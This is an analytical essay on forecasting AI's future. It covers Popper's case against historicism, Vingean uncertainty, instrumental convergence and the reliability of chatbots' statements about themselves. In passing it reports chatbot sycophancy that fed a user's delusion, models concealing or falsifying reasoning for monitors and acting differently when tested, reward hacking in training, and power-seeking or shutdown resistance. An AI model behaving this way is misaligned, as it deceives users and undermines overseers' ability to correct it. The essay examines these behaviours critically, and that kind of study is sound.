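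*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) draws on Festinger's papers, some of them recently unsealed, which include the researchers' own notes. It concludes that the book's main claims were false and that its authors knew it. The group had recruited eagerly before the predicted date. Laughead had written to more than fifty editors and publishers, and a magazine had printed his letter, although the book says that apparently nobody printed it. The group broke up soon after the date passed. Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up, and none of the 24 volumes of her later teachings defends or describes the failed prediction.

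Kelly also found that the observers had influenced what they claimed to observe. The group revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it and walked out, then came back and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message about the spared world only after that. Another observer had invented a dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood, and Martin took it as independent confirmation of her own prophecy.

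Even the published accounts disagree about how many people were committed believers. The 1956 book classed only eight of the 33 people at the Michigan meetings as heavily committed and said that 18 could hardly be called members. A year later, Festinger described a group of 25 to 30 people who believed completely.

Researchers also disagree about how often other religious movements survive a failed prophecy. In *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists*, Dawson (1999) reviewed studies of these movements and concluded that many do. Kelly objects that surviving groups are easier to find than vanished ones, and that some groups counted as survivors in such reviews had not survived. Of five supposed survivors in an influential 1985 review, two had fallen apart at once and a third had lost many members. Studies of Jehovah's Witnesses, who have predicted the end several times, found that failed dates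 hurt recruitment, though the group still exists.

The historian Aaron Gulyas draws a more limited conclusion from the re-examination than Kelly does. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, he points out that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO belief after 1954, and he doubts that flaws in one study undermine the general theory of cognitive dissonance. Kelly agrees that they kept believing in aliens and psychic messages, but counts only belief in the flood prophecy itself. Even by that standard, there is some slight evidence of what Festinger expected, since Laughead later suggested that perhaps it was their spirits that had been lifted.

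The best-known evidence that failed prophecies make believers recruit harder no longer supports that claim. Evidence still supports a more modest claim, that people drop the date but keep the outlook that produced it. When a dated prophecy about AI fails, listeners should check whether the prophet has become less sure of the wider story or has only moved the date. The same applies to company leaders who keep changing their predicted date for superintelligence, and to sceptics who keep changing their list of things AI will never do.

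### What an AI's statements about itself are worth

Martin didn't know that the people who seemed to confirm her beliefs independently had studied them and were playing along. Chatbot users can make a similar mistake, because a chatbot's replies depend heavily on what the user has typed.

A company first trains a language model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing, which includes decades of science fiction about machines that become conscious. It then trains the model further, partly to give answers that people rate highly and partly to describe itself in ways the company has chosen. When a user sends a message, the model generates a likely continuation of the conversation. If the user asks whether someone is trapped behind the chatbot's rules, the question resembles the opening of a familiar science fiction story, and the model may continue it as one.

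Training on people's ratings also encourages a model to agree with its users. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that five AI assistants tended to adapt their answers to the user's stated views, and that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. A chatbot's denial that it is conscious is not much better evidence than a claim that it is, because a company can train a model to give either answer.

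The effect on users can be severe. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 391,562 messages from 19 people's chatbot conversations. All 19 reported psychological harm. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The researchers chose these people because they reported harm, so the figures don't measure how common such conversations are.

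In another case, which Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in the *New York Times* in 2025, ChatGPT convinced a Canadian recruiter named Allan Brooks that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. Over 21 days and about 300 hours of conversation, he asked more than 50 times whether the idea was real, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He stopped believing it after he described the idea to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which had not taken part in the conversation and put the chance that it was true near zero.

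Models may still know something about themselves that outsiders don't. *Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) tested this by asking models about their own behaviour in imagined situations, such as what the second character of their reply to a certain prompt would be. The researchers trained one model to predict its own answers and a second model to predict the first model's answers, using the same records of the first model's behaviour. If the records were the only source of information, the two should have done about equally well. But Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model overall, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. The researchers found no such self-knowledge on more complex tasks.

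Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used a more direct method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He inserted the internal activity pattern for a concept into a running model, then asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it rarely reported one when he had inserted nothing. A model's account of its own reasoning can also be unreliable. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to test questions. When the hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

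All these models are now old. The more capable ones did best in Lindsey's tests, so today's models may have better self-knowledge. They may also be better at concealing it. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes conceal their reasoning or write a false version of it for human monitors. Coxon said models routinely recognise when someone is testing them, and a model that can do this could describe itself differently to testers than to other people.

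In these experiments, researchers could check the models' statements against their behaviour or internal activity. Nobody has a comparable check for "I am awake". A statement such as "I am destined to guide humanity" also depends on events outside the model. Even perfect knowledge of the model's workings would not be enough to predict which laws governments will pass or what goals a company will give its successors. A chatbot that predicts its own destiny is forecasting mostly from public information, so it needs a good forecasting record before anyone relies on it, just as a person would.

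Users can check an AI's answer by asking the question neutrally in a new conversation with no stored memories, then asking again as someone who plainly hopes for the opposite answer. If the reply follows the questioner's hopes each time, it gives no reason to think the claim more or less likely. Hearing the same message about the Spiral from many users adds little evidence, since they have mostly consulted copies of a few models that learned from overlapping text. An AI's behavior is better evidence than its statements. If a model says it will resist being shut down and then does so in a careful test, the resistance is equally strong evidence whether or not the model announced it.

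## Whether the course of history can be predicted at all

Karl Popper believed he could prove that nobody, however honest and well informed, can yet know the future course of history. If he was right, we can reject some prophecies about AI without examining the evidence for them.

### Popper's argument

Popper argued against historicism, the belief that history follows laws or trends that people can use to predict its future. His main example was Marxism. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) summarises Marx's theory as the claim that feudalism has to give way to capitalism, capitalism to socialism and socialism to communism. *Philosophy and Ideology* (Jordan, 1963) reports that the Bolshevik leader Nikolai Bukharin thought Marxists could predict the direction of social change but not its speed. People who say that superintelligence is certain and only its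 date is uncertain make the same kind of claim.

Philosophers had generally used "historicism" for a very different view, that every period and culture is unique. In *Historical Laws*, a review for Partisan Review (1959), Herbert Marcuse complained that Popper had built the view he attacked from parts of unrelated theories, and that it was often unclear who had held it. This is a fair criticism of Popper as a historian of ideas, but it doesn't affect his argument, which applies to anyone who holds the view.

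Popper had worked out his main objections by 1935. As *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts, he thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he announced that he had now refuted it, in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
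3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history, meaning a science of historical development that supports predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore the basic aim of historicism is mistaken, and historicism collapses.

McDonough illustrates this reasoning with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food.

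Popper immediately limited his conclusion. Economists can still predict that certain developments will occur under certain conditions. His argument applies to historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them.

### Can anyone foresee a discovery?

The argument depends mostly on the claim that nobody can predict future knowledge. Popper found this claim convincing in itself, because people can't know today what they will only find out tomorrow. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave an example, which Masrani quotes in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is, and the prophet describes the rim, the hub and the spokes. By describing the wheel, the prophet has already invented it, so nobody can invent it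 later as predicted.

Popper conceded that this kind of reasoning wasn't a logical proof, so he wrote a longer proof. It had reached its final form by 1962, according to the London Review of Books, but he didn't publish it until 1982, in *The Open Universe*. He aimed to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Popper credited the technique to a personal communication from Alan Turing in about 1950.

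One reason to expect such a limit is that a machine predicting itself in full would need a description of itself making the prediction, which would have to include that description, and so on. Self-prediction can also lead to contradiction. Suppose a computer can answer only "yes" or "no", and someone asks it whether its answer to this very question will be "no". Either answer would be false, however much memory or speed the computer had.

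Popper extended the result from single predictors to whole societies. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge. If an AI joins a society's scientists, the society would have to predict the AI as well.

A limit on self-prediction means that a predictor can't foresee all of its own results, but it may still foresee many of them. A schoolteacher knows on Monday most of what she will work out on the blackboard on Friday. The wheel example is also about radically new concepts, and much of what people discover is not radically new. Chemists who measure the boiling point of a new compound learn something, but they know in advance what kind of answer to expect.

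### Laws, trends and conditions

Popper argued that scientific predictions are typically conditional. A physicist can say under what conditions a boiler will explode, and an economist can say that a black market will develop if goods are short, the government controls prices and nobody punishes offenders. Popper was answering historicists, who have long argued that if astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, social scientists should be able to predict revolutions.

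An unconditional prediction is sound when it combines a conditional prediction with evidence that the conditions hold. A doctor who has diagnosed scarlet fever, for example, can predict a rash. Over long periods, this works only for systems that are what Popper called "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". The planets fit that description because vast empty space separates them from anything that might disturb them. The conditions of human society keep changing, and much of what happens in it has never happened before, so it doesn't fit the description.

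Popper also accused historicists of confusing trends with laws. A law holds everywhere and always, whereas a trend describes what has happened in some place over some period and lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. Popper accepted that trends exist and that people can use them, but he thought a trend needs an explanation before anyone can rely on it. He said historicists cannot imagine what would make a favourite trend stop, and he called this a poverty of imagination.

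This suggests asking anyone who extrapolates progress in AI what would stop it. If they can think of nothing, they are treating the trend as a law. If they name something, such as a war over Taiwan or a treaty on chips, their prediction is conditional on that not happening, and other people can judge how likely it is.

The philosopher Richard Hudelson objected in 1980 that Popper had not shown laws of social development to be impossible, and that Marx had not confused trends with laws in the way Popper supposed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Peter Turchin's cliodynamics is an attempt to find general principles of historical change by building mathematical models of societies and testing them against historical data. Turchin agrees with Popper, though, that such models don't support prophecy. Even with a true law about, say, inequality and civil unrest, a forecaster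 would know only what to expect if inequality rose and nothing else intervened.

### Where the argument falls short

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the claim about future knowledge is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, nobody knows any of it now. But that doesn't show that there will be any such knowledge. A professor might tell students before an exam, "You won't know the right answers to some questions, because you can't know the answers you don't know." The reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains a question the students can't answer.

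The objection succeeds against Popper's claim to have refuted historicism for strictly logical reasons, because logic alone can't show that the future holds important surprises. The evidence for such surprises is historical and, as Mises Wire agrees, very strong. But Popper's argument then depends on the generalisation that new knowledge has kept changing the course of history and will go on doing so, which is a weak form of historicism. Popper therefore can't rule out every broad prediction about the future, because his own argument depends on one.

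"Strongly influences" also doesn't mean "completely determines". Everyone who will be 40 in 2060 has already been born, so demographers have an upper limit on how many there will be. A new vaccine or weapon could change how many survive, but no discovery can raise that limit. Popper's inference is sound if "the course of history" means all the important developments. It doesn't rule out knowing some of them in advance, and a prophecy about AI may require predicting only one of them.

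People can also predict that someone will solve a problem without knowing the solution. At the start of the twentieth century some people foresaw television, though they had no idea how to build a set. When President Kennedy proposed in 1961 to land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, NASA had not yet decided how to get him there and back. It chose a method in 1962 and succeeded in 1969. In 1971 President Nixon asked for a similar effort to cure cancer, which still kills millions of people a year. How confident people can be that a solution is coming depends on how much of the problem they already understand. Engineers in 1961 knew the physics of flying to the Moon and roughly which machines they lacked, but nobody in 1971 knew enough about cancer to say what was missing.

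Marcuse objected to the argument on different grounds. He wrote in Partisan Review that knowledge changes history only once a society accepts it, and that societies accept what fits their needs and abilities. Since scholars can observe those needs and abilities, they can project the course of history. Simultaneous discoveries offer him some support. Newton and Leibniz independently developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace independently developed the theory of natural selection, which suggests that some ideas are likely to emerge once the groundwork exists. But nobody in 1800 could have worked out Darwin's theory from the needs of Victorian society. Marcuse's point helps predict roughly when people will make discoveries they are already looking for, but it helps much less with ideas that nobody has had.

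Finally, an outsider may be able to predict what an insider can't. If a computer has to print a prediction of whether a woman will press button 0 or button 1, and she always reads it and presses the other button, the prediction will be wrong even if the computer has complete information about her. An observer who understands both of them and tells them nothing can correctly predict the printout and the button. The computer fails because its prediction affects what she does, so it would fail even if physical laws determined everything that happened.

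Some groups know what others have yet to learn, although humanity as a whole has no silent observer. For example, an AI company that has tested an unreleased model knows in December what the public may find out in spring. A superintelligence might similarly foresee much of what human scientists would discover without its help. But it couldn't foresee all its own discoveries, which would probably affect history more than theirs.

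### Deutsch on probability and AI

Deutsch builds on Popper but goes further. *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a forum discussion, summarises a talk he gave to the Oxford Transhumanists. Deutsch argued that people don't know what outcomes are possible, what steps lead to them or what options they will have. He concluded that people can't weigh future outcomes by probability, and that the idea of probability doesn't apply. If he is right, a forecast of "a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2035" is as mistaken as a prophecy that it will certainly arrive.

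That conclusion is too strong, because a forecaster can answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an AI will pass an agreed set of tests by 2035, without listing every possible path. Superforecasters have also given useful probabilities for elections and wars, even though these depend on the ideas people come up with and the decisions they make. Their record covers short horizons, so it doesn't show that probabilities for 2100 mean much.

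Deutsch's premises make extreme confidence hard to justify. Suppose a forecaster thinks an outcome is 95% likely unless somebody makes a discovery nobody has yet imagined, and puts the chance of such a discovery at 30%. If the discovery would certainly prevent the outcome, the outcome's overall probability is 0.7 × 0.95, or 66.5%. If the discovery would certainly bring it about, the probability is 96.5%. The forecaster may reasonably choose a figure between the two, but can't reach 99% without changing one of the estimates. Someone who wants to be at least 99% sure, whatever an unimagined discovery might do, has to put the chance of one at 1% or less, which is hard to believe over fifty years.

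Deutsch also thinks that prophecy is biased towards pessimism, because people can often see a problem coming but can't see solutions that nobody has thought of. This is a useful warning against assuming that AI safety research will stay where it is. But knowledge that nobody has imagined yet can also be dangerous. Nobody in 1900 worried about nuclear weapons, because the physics behind them hadn't been discovered. One participant in the forum discussion asked how Deutsch could know which way predictions err if the future is unknowable.

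Another objection was that Deutsch makes predictions himself. He argued in the talk that technological progress can continue without limit, and that open, peaceful societies will advance faster than violent ones. Critics replied that European colonisers were violent and still won. His defenders said the colonisers' societies were still more open to new ideas. They also said his optimism is conditional, because he holds that people can solve their problems if they learn how, but doesn't predict that they will. On that reading he is consistent, but his optimism gives no reason to think humanity will survive.

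Deutsch holds that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, would be a person that creates new explanations, and that nobody could predict what it would come to know. Some of his followers add that language models can only recombine what is in their training data. That claim was easier to believe before AI systems began to settle famous open problems in mathematics, although a proof is not the same as a new theory of how the world works. Other followers are confident that a superintelligence would be kind, on the grounds that moral progress goes with intellectual progress. But they can't be sure of this if they also accept that nobody can foresee what such a mind will think.

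### Masrani's case against longtermism

Longtermism is the view that improving the very distant future is a moral priority, largely because so many people may live in it. Its supporters often say the best way to do so is to reduce the risk of extinction, including extinction caused by AI. Masrani uses Popper's argument to reject the whole approach as a new version of historicism.

The philosopher Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that climate scientists make useful statements about 2100, so long-range prediction can't be impossible in the sense that matters for decisions. He thought that predicting dangerous AI might be harder than predicting the climate, but was the same kind of problem. He added that a temperature forecast for 2100 is of little use if AI kills everyone in 2050.

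Masrani replies that climate forecasts rest on laws and AI forecasts only on trends. The greenhouse effect will still operate in 2100, just as gravity will bring Halley's Comet back in 2061, whereas the number of transistors on a chip may stop doubling at any time. The difference is real, since no law of physics connects the size of a computer to the goals of the AI it runs. But temperatures in 2100 also depend on how much fuel people burn, and therefore on what they invent. Climate scientists deal with this by making conditional predictions of roughly how much warming to expect if emissions follow a given path. Researchers can make conditional predictions about AI too, though with weaker theories behind them.

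Masrani's own evidence also weakens the contrast. He cites a 2008 survey in which 94% of climate scientists agreed that the climate was changing, but only 19% thought that models did a good job of predicting sea levels fifty years ahead. Knowing the relevant laws was evidently not enough to predict sea levels well. Daniel's view that the two problems differ in degree fits this evidence better than a sharp distinction does.

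Masrani is more persuasive about very large numbers. He discusses a paper on longtermism that sets out six scenarios, each with a duration in centuries and a number of lives per century. In the smallest, humanity stays on Earth for 10⁴ centuries with 10¹⁰ lives in each, which gives 10¹⁴ future lives. In the largest, digital minds fill the Milky Way, which gives 10⁴⁵. Masrani calls this the mistake of extending a line forever. The multiplication itself is harmless, because it gives only the number of lives there would be if the scenario came true.

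These totals become a problem when someone uses them to make a decision. Even at a probability of one in a billion, the largest scenario contributes 10³⁶ expected lives, which is 10²² times as many as the smallest scenario would contribute if it were certain. The decision then depends almost entirely on whether that probability is one in a billion, one in a trillion or zero. Nobody has the evidence to distinguish between these, and undiscovered knowledge is one of the main reasons. However, anyone who thinks AI might kill the people alive today has reason enough to worry about it without such sums.

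Masrani also objects to longtermism on moral grounds, arguing that supporters who believe a glorious future is coming may neglect people who are suffering now. Masrani likens this to a trap Popper fell into as a young man, when he briefly accepted the communist argument that socialism was bound to come and that resisting it would only cause more deaths. Popper later summed up the command he had felt as "Help to bring about the inevitable!" The objection applies to people who want to hurry superintelligence along because they think it will arrive anyway, but it applies poorly to those who fear extinction, since they think the good future may never come.

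### Which claims about AI the argument reaches

Many writers treat the technological singularity as the inevitable result of progress in computing, or of human history as a whole. In *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*, Silcox places such speculation on the border between what Popper called technological prediction and what he condemned as prophecy. A technological prediction tells people what they have to do to get a result. In Popper's example, people can't stop a typhoon, but an engineer can predict what kind of shelter will withstand it.

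The singularity is a borderline case because people would have to build it, yet it is supposed to mark the limit of human understanding. Engineers can reason about how to build a superintelligence, at least if it needs only larger and better versions of existing systems. In that case it resembles the goal set in 1961 of landing on the Moon. If Deutsch is right that it needs a new theory of knowledge, it resembles the goal set in 1971 of curing cancer, and predicted dates for it deserve little trust. Events after the singularity would be even harder to predict. Silcox thinks that imagining life among superior minds should make us more sceptical than Popper was about understanding our own history.

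Popper's argument is a serious problem for Kurzweil's schedule, because his brain-linking robots depend on a series of inventions that nobody has made. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow change could also fail, for instance if somebody found a much faster way to test drugs. But they present it as the middle of a range of outcomes, which allows for surprises.

Yudkowsky and Soares largely avoid Popper's objection because their claim covers only machines built with something like present techniques and understanding. A discovery that made superintelligence safe would not refute them, because it would change that understanding. Popper's argument therefore can't settle whether they are right, and critics have to address their reasons. But as people learn more, the claim becomes less useful for predicting what will actually happen.

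McDonough argues that Popper refuted only historicists who claim scientific support, such as Marx, and not those who rely on intuition, such as Oswald Spengler, who believed he could feel the destiny of civilisations. Believers in the Spiral could escape Popper's refutation by saying that they too rely on intuition. But they would then be admitting that they have no scientific grounds for the prophecy, and other people would have no reason to share their confidence.

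Popper's argument counts most against claims like the example, that a superintelligent AI is coming and will decide the course of history whatever anyone does, because the claim is unconditional and concerns a future that undiscovered knowledge will shape. Nobody can know in detail how that future will go or be entitled to certainty about its outline. People can still estimate the probability that superintelligence will exist by 2035, or say what they would expect it to do under stated conditions. They may also be able to predict how a process will end without knowing the steps, as when a novice playing a chess champion expects to lose but can't say how.

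## What can be predicted about an agent smarter than the forecaster

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. Vinge came to think Campbell was right, because an author can't work out what a character much smarter than the author would do. He expected history to become just as hard to predict once such minds existed. But a forecaster often needs to predict only the outcome, without working out every action that leads to it as a novelist must.

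### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

In 1997 the IBM chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could always tell where Deep Blue would move could have played as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they can't have known its moves in advance. They did know that it would try to win, and the better they made it, the surer they could be that it would succeed. Being unsure of a smarter agent's next action while confident of the result is called Vingean uncertainty.

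In one thought experiment, an observer assigns a probability to every legal move before each of Deep Blue's turns in a chess game. A second machine picks its moves at random, using the observer's probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win and the random machine to lose. A strange move by Deep Blue is probably a good one whose purpose the observer missed, while a strange move by the random machine is probably a blunder. The observer can predict Deep Blue's result only by knowing that it picks moves because they lead to a win.

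*Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the AI theory website Arbital, restricts the principle to activities too complicated for perfect play. Noughts and crosses is simple enough that a person who knows the basic strategy can always draw, even against a superintelligence. The principle is about what forecasters can foresee with their own minds in the time they have. A reader objected on the site that somebody could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its calculations on paper, which is true but would take an absurdly long time.

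How well a forecaster can predict an agent also depends on the range of actions available to it. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of a novice who can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. An AI that can send emails, hire people and write software has far more options, and some might rely on facts that people haven't discovered. Someone in the 11th century could have understood cooling a house with river water, but wouldn't have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution. People therefore can't be sure that a safeguard blocks every method a superintelligence might find.

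### What the impossibility proofs rule out

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned Vinge's point into a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
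5. The supposition is therefore false, and nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The third step works only if the person can predict every decision, or nearly every one. A child can predict that a superintelligence will answer "4" when asked for 2 + 2 without becoming a genius. The proof therefore shows only that a person will fail to predict some of the decisions, which could be one in a million or nearly all of them. Someone who owns a copy of the system could also predict its answers by running the copy, without becoming any smarter.

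Yampolskiy accepts that people may still predict better than chance. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, add that the proof relies on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence and leaves room for predictions that are imperfect but good enough. How good a prediction needs to be depends on its purpose. A bank that uses an AI to trade shares needs to know that the AI won't bet more than the bank owns, but doesn't need to know which shares it will buy.

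Computer science provides a more rigorous limit. In 1953 Henry Rice published a proof, now called Rice's theorem, that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever delete a file. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, deletes a file if the answer is "no" and stops harmlessly if the answer is "yes". The checker would be wrong about this program whatever it answered, so no such checker can exist. Brcic and Yampolskiy report a corollary about superintelligence, that no method can always recognise in advance that a program will harm people.

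The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but people can still analyse particular ones. A program that prints one word and stops will never delete a file, and engineers can use only programs simple enough to check. They can also find out what any program does in its first million steps by running it that long. The obstacle with today's AI is more practical. A large model consists of hundreds of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet read them well enough to say how it will behave.

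Rough prediction can also be easy where exact prediction is impossible. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of these, the only way to learn the exact pattern after a million steps is to compute all million steps. Israeli and Goldenfeld could still predict the large-scale behaviour of some such systems, using simpler rules that left out the details.

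Prediction is also limited when two intelligent agents try to outguess each other. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), the statistician Dean Foster and the economist Peyton Young imagine two people, A and B, who each turn a coin to heads or tails once a day. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream; if both show tails, a milkshake. If A shows heads and B tails, A buys B a cola; if A shows tails and B heads, a bag of crisps. Neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

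Suppose A predicts that B will play tails, so A plays tails to win the milkshake. If B is a good predictor, B foresees this and plays heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Both can be good predictors only if at least one of them chooses at random, so that there is no definite choice to foresee. A rational player does that only when both options have exactly the same expected value. If B thinks A will play heads with a probability of 12.7%, then B's expected value from heads (0.127 times the value of buying an ice cream plus 0.873 times the value of eating crisps) must equal B's expected value from tails (0.127 times the value of drinking a cola plus 0.873 times the value of buying a milkshake). People's tastes can vary continuously, so the chance of an exact tie is zero.

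Foster and Young extended this argument to players who plan ahead, and proved that in games like this one, at least one player almost certainly never learns to predict the other. The theorem assumes that the players have opposed interests, are perfectly rational and learn about each other only from past moves. An outside observer may still see regularities. In games like matching pennies, if each player assumes that the other will keep playing heads as often as before, and responds as well as possible, the share of rounds in which each plays heads settles down in the long run.

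The theorem applies best to an AI that wants to escape and overseers who judge it only by its behaviour. It doesn't apply if the overseers can read the AI's internal workings, or if the agents share an interest, such as two drivers who want to avoid a collision and are happy to be predictable.

Some things about a superintelligence are predictable whatever it wants, because physical laws constrain it too. Yampolskiy repeats the example that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. To predict more than such limits, forecasters need some idea of what the agent is trying to achieve.

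### Three grounds for predicting its aims

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed three ways to predict a superintelligence's motives. They yield endpoint predictions, which describe where a process ends but not how it gets there.

**Design.** If programmers can give an AI a goal that it will keep, people can predict the AI's aims from the programmers' aims. Deep Blue's goal was predictable for this reason. In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom suggested that the values an AI's makers are likely to choose define a few possible futures, and that the world would probably settle into one of them.

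Companies don't write goals into today's language models, however. They reward behaviour during training, and the result may differ from what they wanted. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a system trained to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top surface when it let go, so it learned to stand the red brick on end instead. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when it was put in an environment full of keys.

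An AI made from a human template, such as a detailed copy of someone's brain, might inherit that person's motives. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they might also acquire something like human values. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, a danger the computer scientist Stuart Russell had described. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

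The reply is a reason to doubt that a very capable AI would take instructions too literally. It is weaker evidence about the AI's motives, because a system can understand what people value without valuing it, just as con artists understand honesty without being honest.

**Instrumental convergence.** Bostrom's remaining ground for prediction doesn't depend on knowing the AI's final goal. Agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as survival, resources and greater intelligence. For example, an AI that wanted only to calculate more digits of π would have reason to seek more computers, which would let it calculate more digits, and to avoid being switched off, which would stop it calculating.

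Thorstad points out that the standard statement of this thesis runs together claims of different strength:

- Survival, resources and the like would help an agent to achieve a wide range of goals.
- Many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.
- Many would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

The argument that AI will destroy humanity depends on the last claim, but the usual reasoning supports only the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

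Defenders of the argument can answer that an AI may have no such scruples, and that the whole problem is whether it does. But then the argument rests mostly on the assumption that the AI has badly wrong values, and convergence explains only why such values would be dangerous. Thorstad accepts that AIs will probably be misaligned to some degree, though even an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. He doubts that any existing example suggests an AI so indifferent that it would trade humanity's future for power.

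Researchers have also tried to prove that agents tend to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) modelled power as the ability to reach valuable states later, and showed that in a certain sense most possible goals favour keeping options open. For example, suppose a path forks, with one destination on the left and three on the right. If a traveller's favourite destination is picked at random, there is a 75% chance that it lies to the right, so most possible travellers turn right. Being switched off is like taking the left branch, because it leaves the agent with few later options.

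This mathematics shows that developers can't expect an AI to accept shutdown by default and have to find a way to train it to do so. It doesn't show that a trained AI will seek power. Developers don't pick an AI's goals at random, and training might strongly favour the minority of goals that would lead an AI to accept being switched off. Keeping options open is also much milder than taking control of the world.

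### Testing the ice cube analogy

Yudkowsky and Soares's distinction between easy and hard calls depends on the idea that an outcome can be predictable even when the path to it is not. Besides the lottery ticket, they use the example of an ice cube in a glass of hot water. Nobody can calculate where each molecule will be ten minutes later, but everyone knows the ice will melt. Similarly, they consider it an easy call that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, and a hard call how it would do so.

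Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call". Some of the examples are made in hindsight, such as the claim that someone in 1975 could have foreseen that future chess programs wouldn't throw away their queens. Others are predictions about superintelligent machines and human extinction. The book also mentions one easy call that failed. In 1972 the flight attendant Vesna Vulović survived a plane crash that anyone would have expected to kill her.

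Examples chosen in hindsight don't show how reliable easy calls are. To measure that, somebody would have to collect predictions that people considered easy at the time and count how many failed. Quirk also objects that the comparison with physics suggests a confidence that only natural laws deserve.

An ice cube melts in hot water because heat flows from the water to the ice, and because the molecules can be arranged in vastly more ways as water than as ice. People have also watched it happen many times. Predictions about chess programs rest on a known goal, fixed rules and a long record of games. The table compares these grounds for prediction with what forecasters know about a superintelligence.

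| | Ice cube | Chess program | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives the process | A known law of heat flow | A goal that programmers wrote | Goals produced by training, which nobody can yet read reliably |
| What can happen | Nearly all arrangements of the molecules are liquid | Whatever the rules of chess allow | Whatever physics allows, including methods nobody has discovered |
| Past cases | Countless | A very large number of games | None, though weaker AIs exist |

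The claim most like the law of heat flow is that nearly all the goals an AI could have would leave no room for people. Even if that is true, it doesn't settle which goals training will produce. Nearly all possible arrangements of metal and plastic fail to fly, but aircraft fly reliably because engineers don't arrange the parts at random. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that nobody understands AI the way engineers understand aircraft. That is a serious reason for worry, but it makes the prediction depend on how well developers can steer training, which is an open engineering question that counting possible goals can't answer.

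The comparison with chess also takes the starting position for granted. The best chess program will lose with a lone king against a king and queen if its opponent knows the standard checkmate. Greater intelligence makes victory likely only if the position still offers a way to win. A superintelligence that already ran factories and armies would have a much better starting position than one confined to a closely watched computer.

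### Three questions the reviewers leave open

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the national security site Lawfare, Kraus (2025) accepts that the danger is real but argues that Yudkowsky and Soares can't be sure of the outcome. The three questions are how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

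The book compares alignment with three kinds of difficult engineering. Engineers can't retrieve a space probe for repairs after launch. A nuclear reaction can grow faster than its operators can respond. Computer security has to withstand an intelligent opponent who looks for any gap. Kraus answers that other comparisons are more encouraging. The book also likens AI training to evolution, which produced humans who love ice cream and other foods that didn't exist when their tastes evolved. But evolution had no engineers who could pause it, test the results and make corrections.

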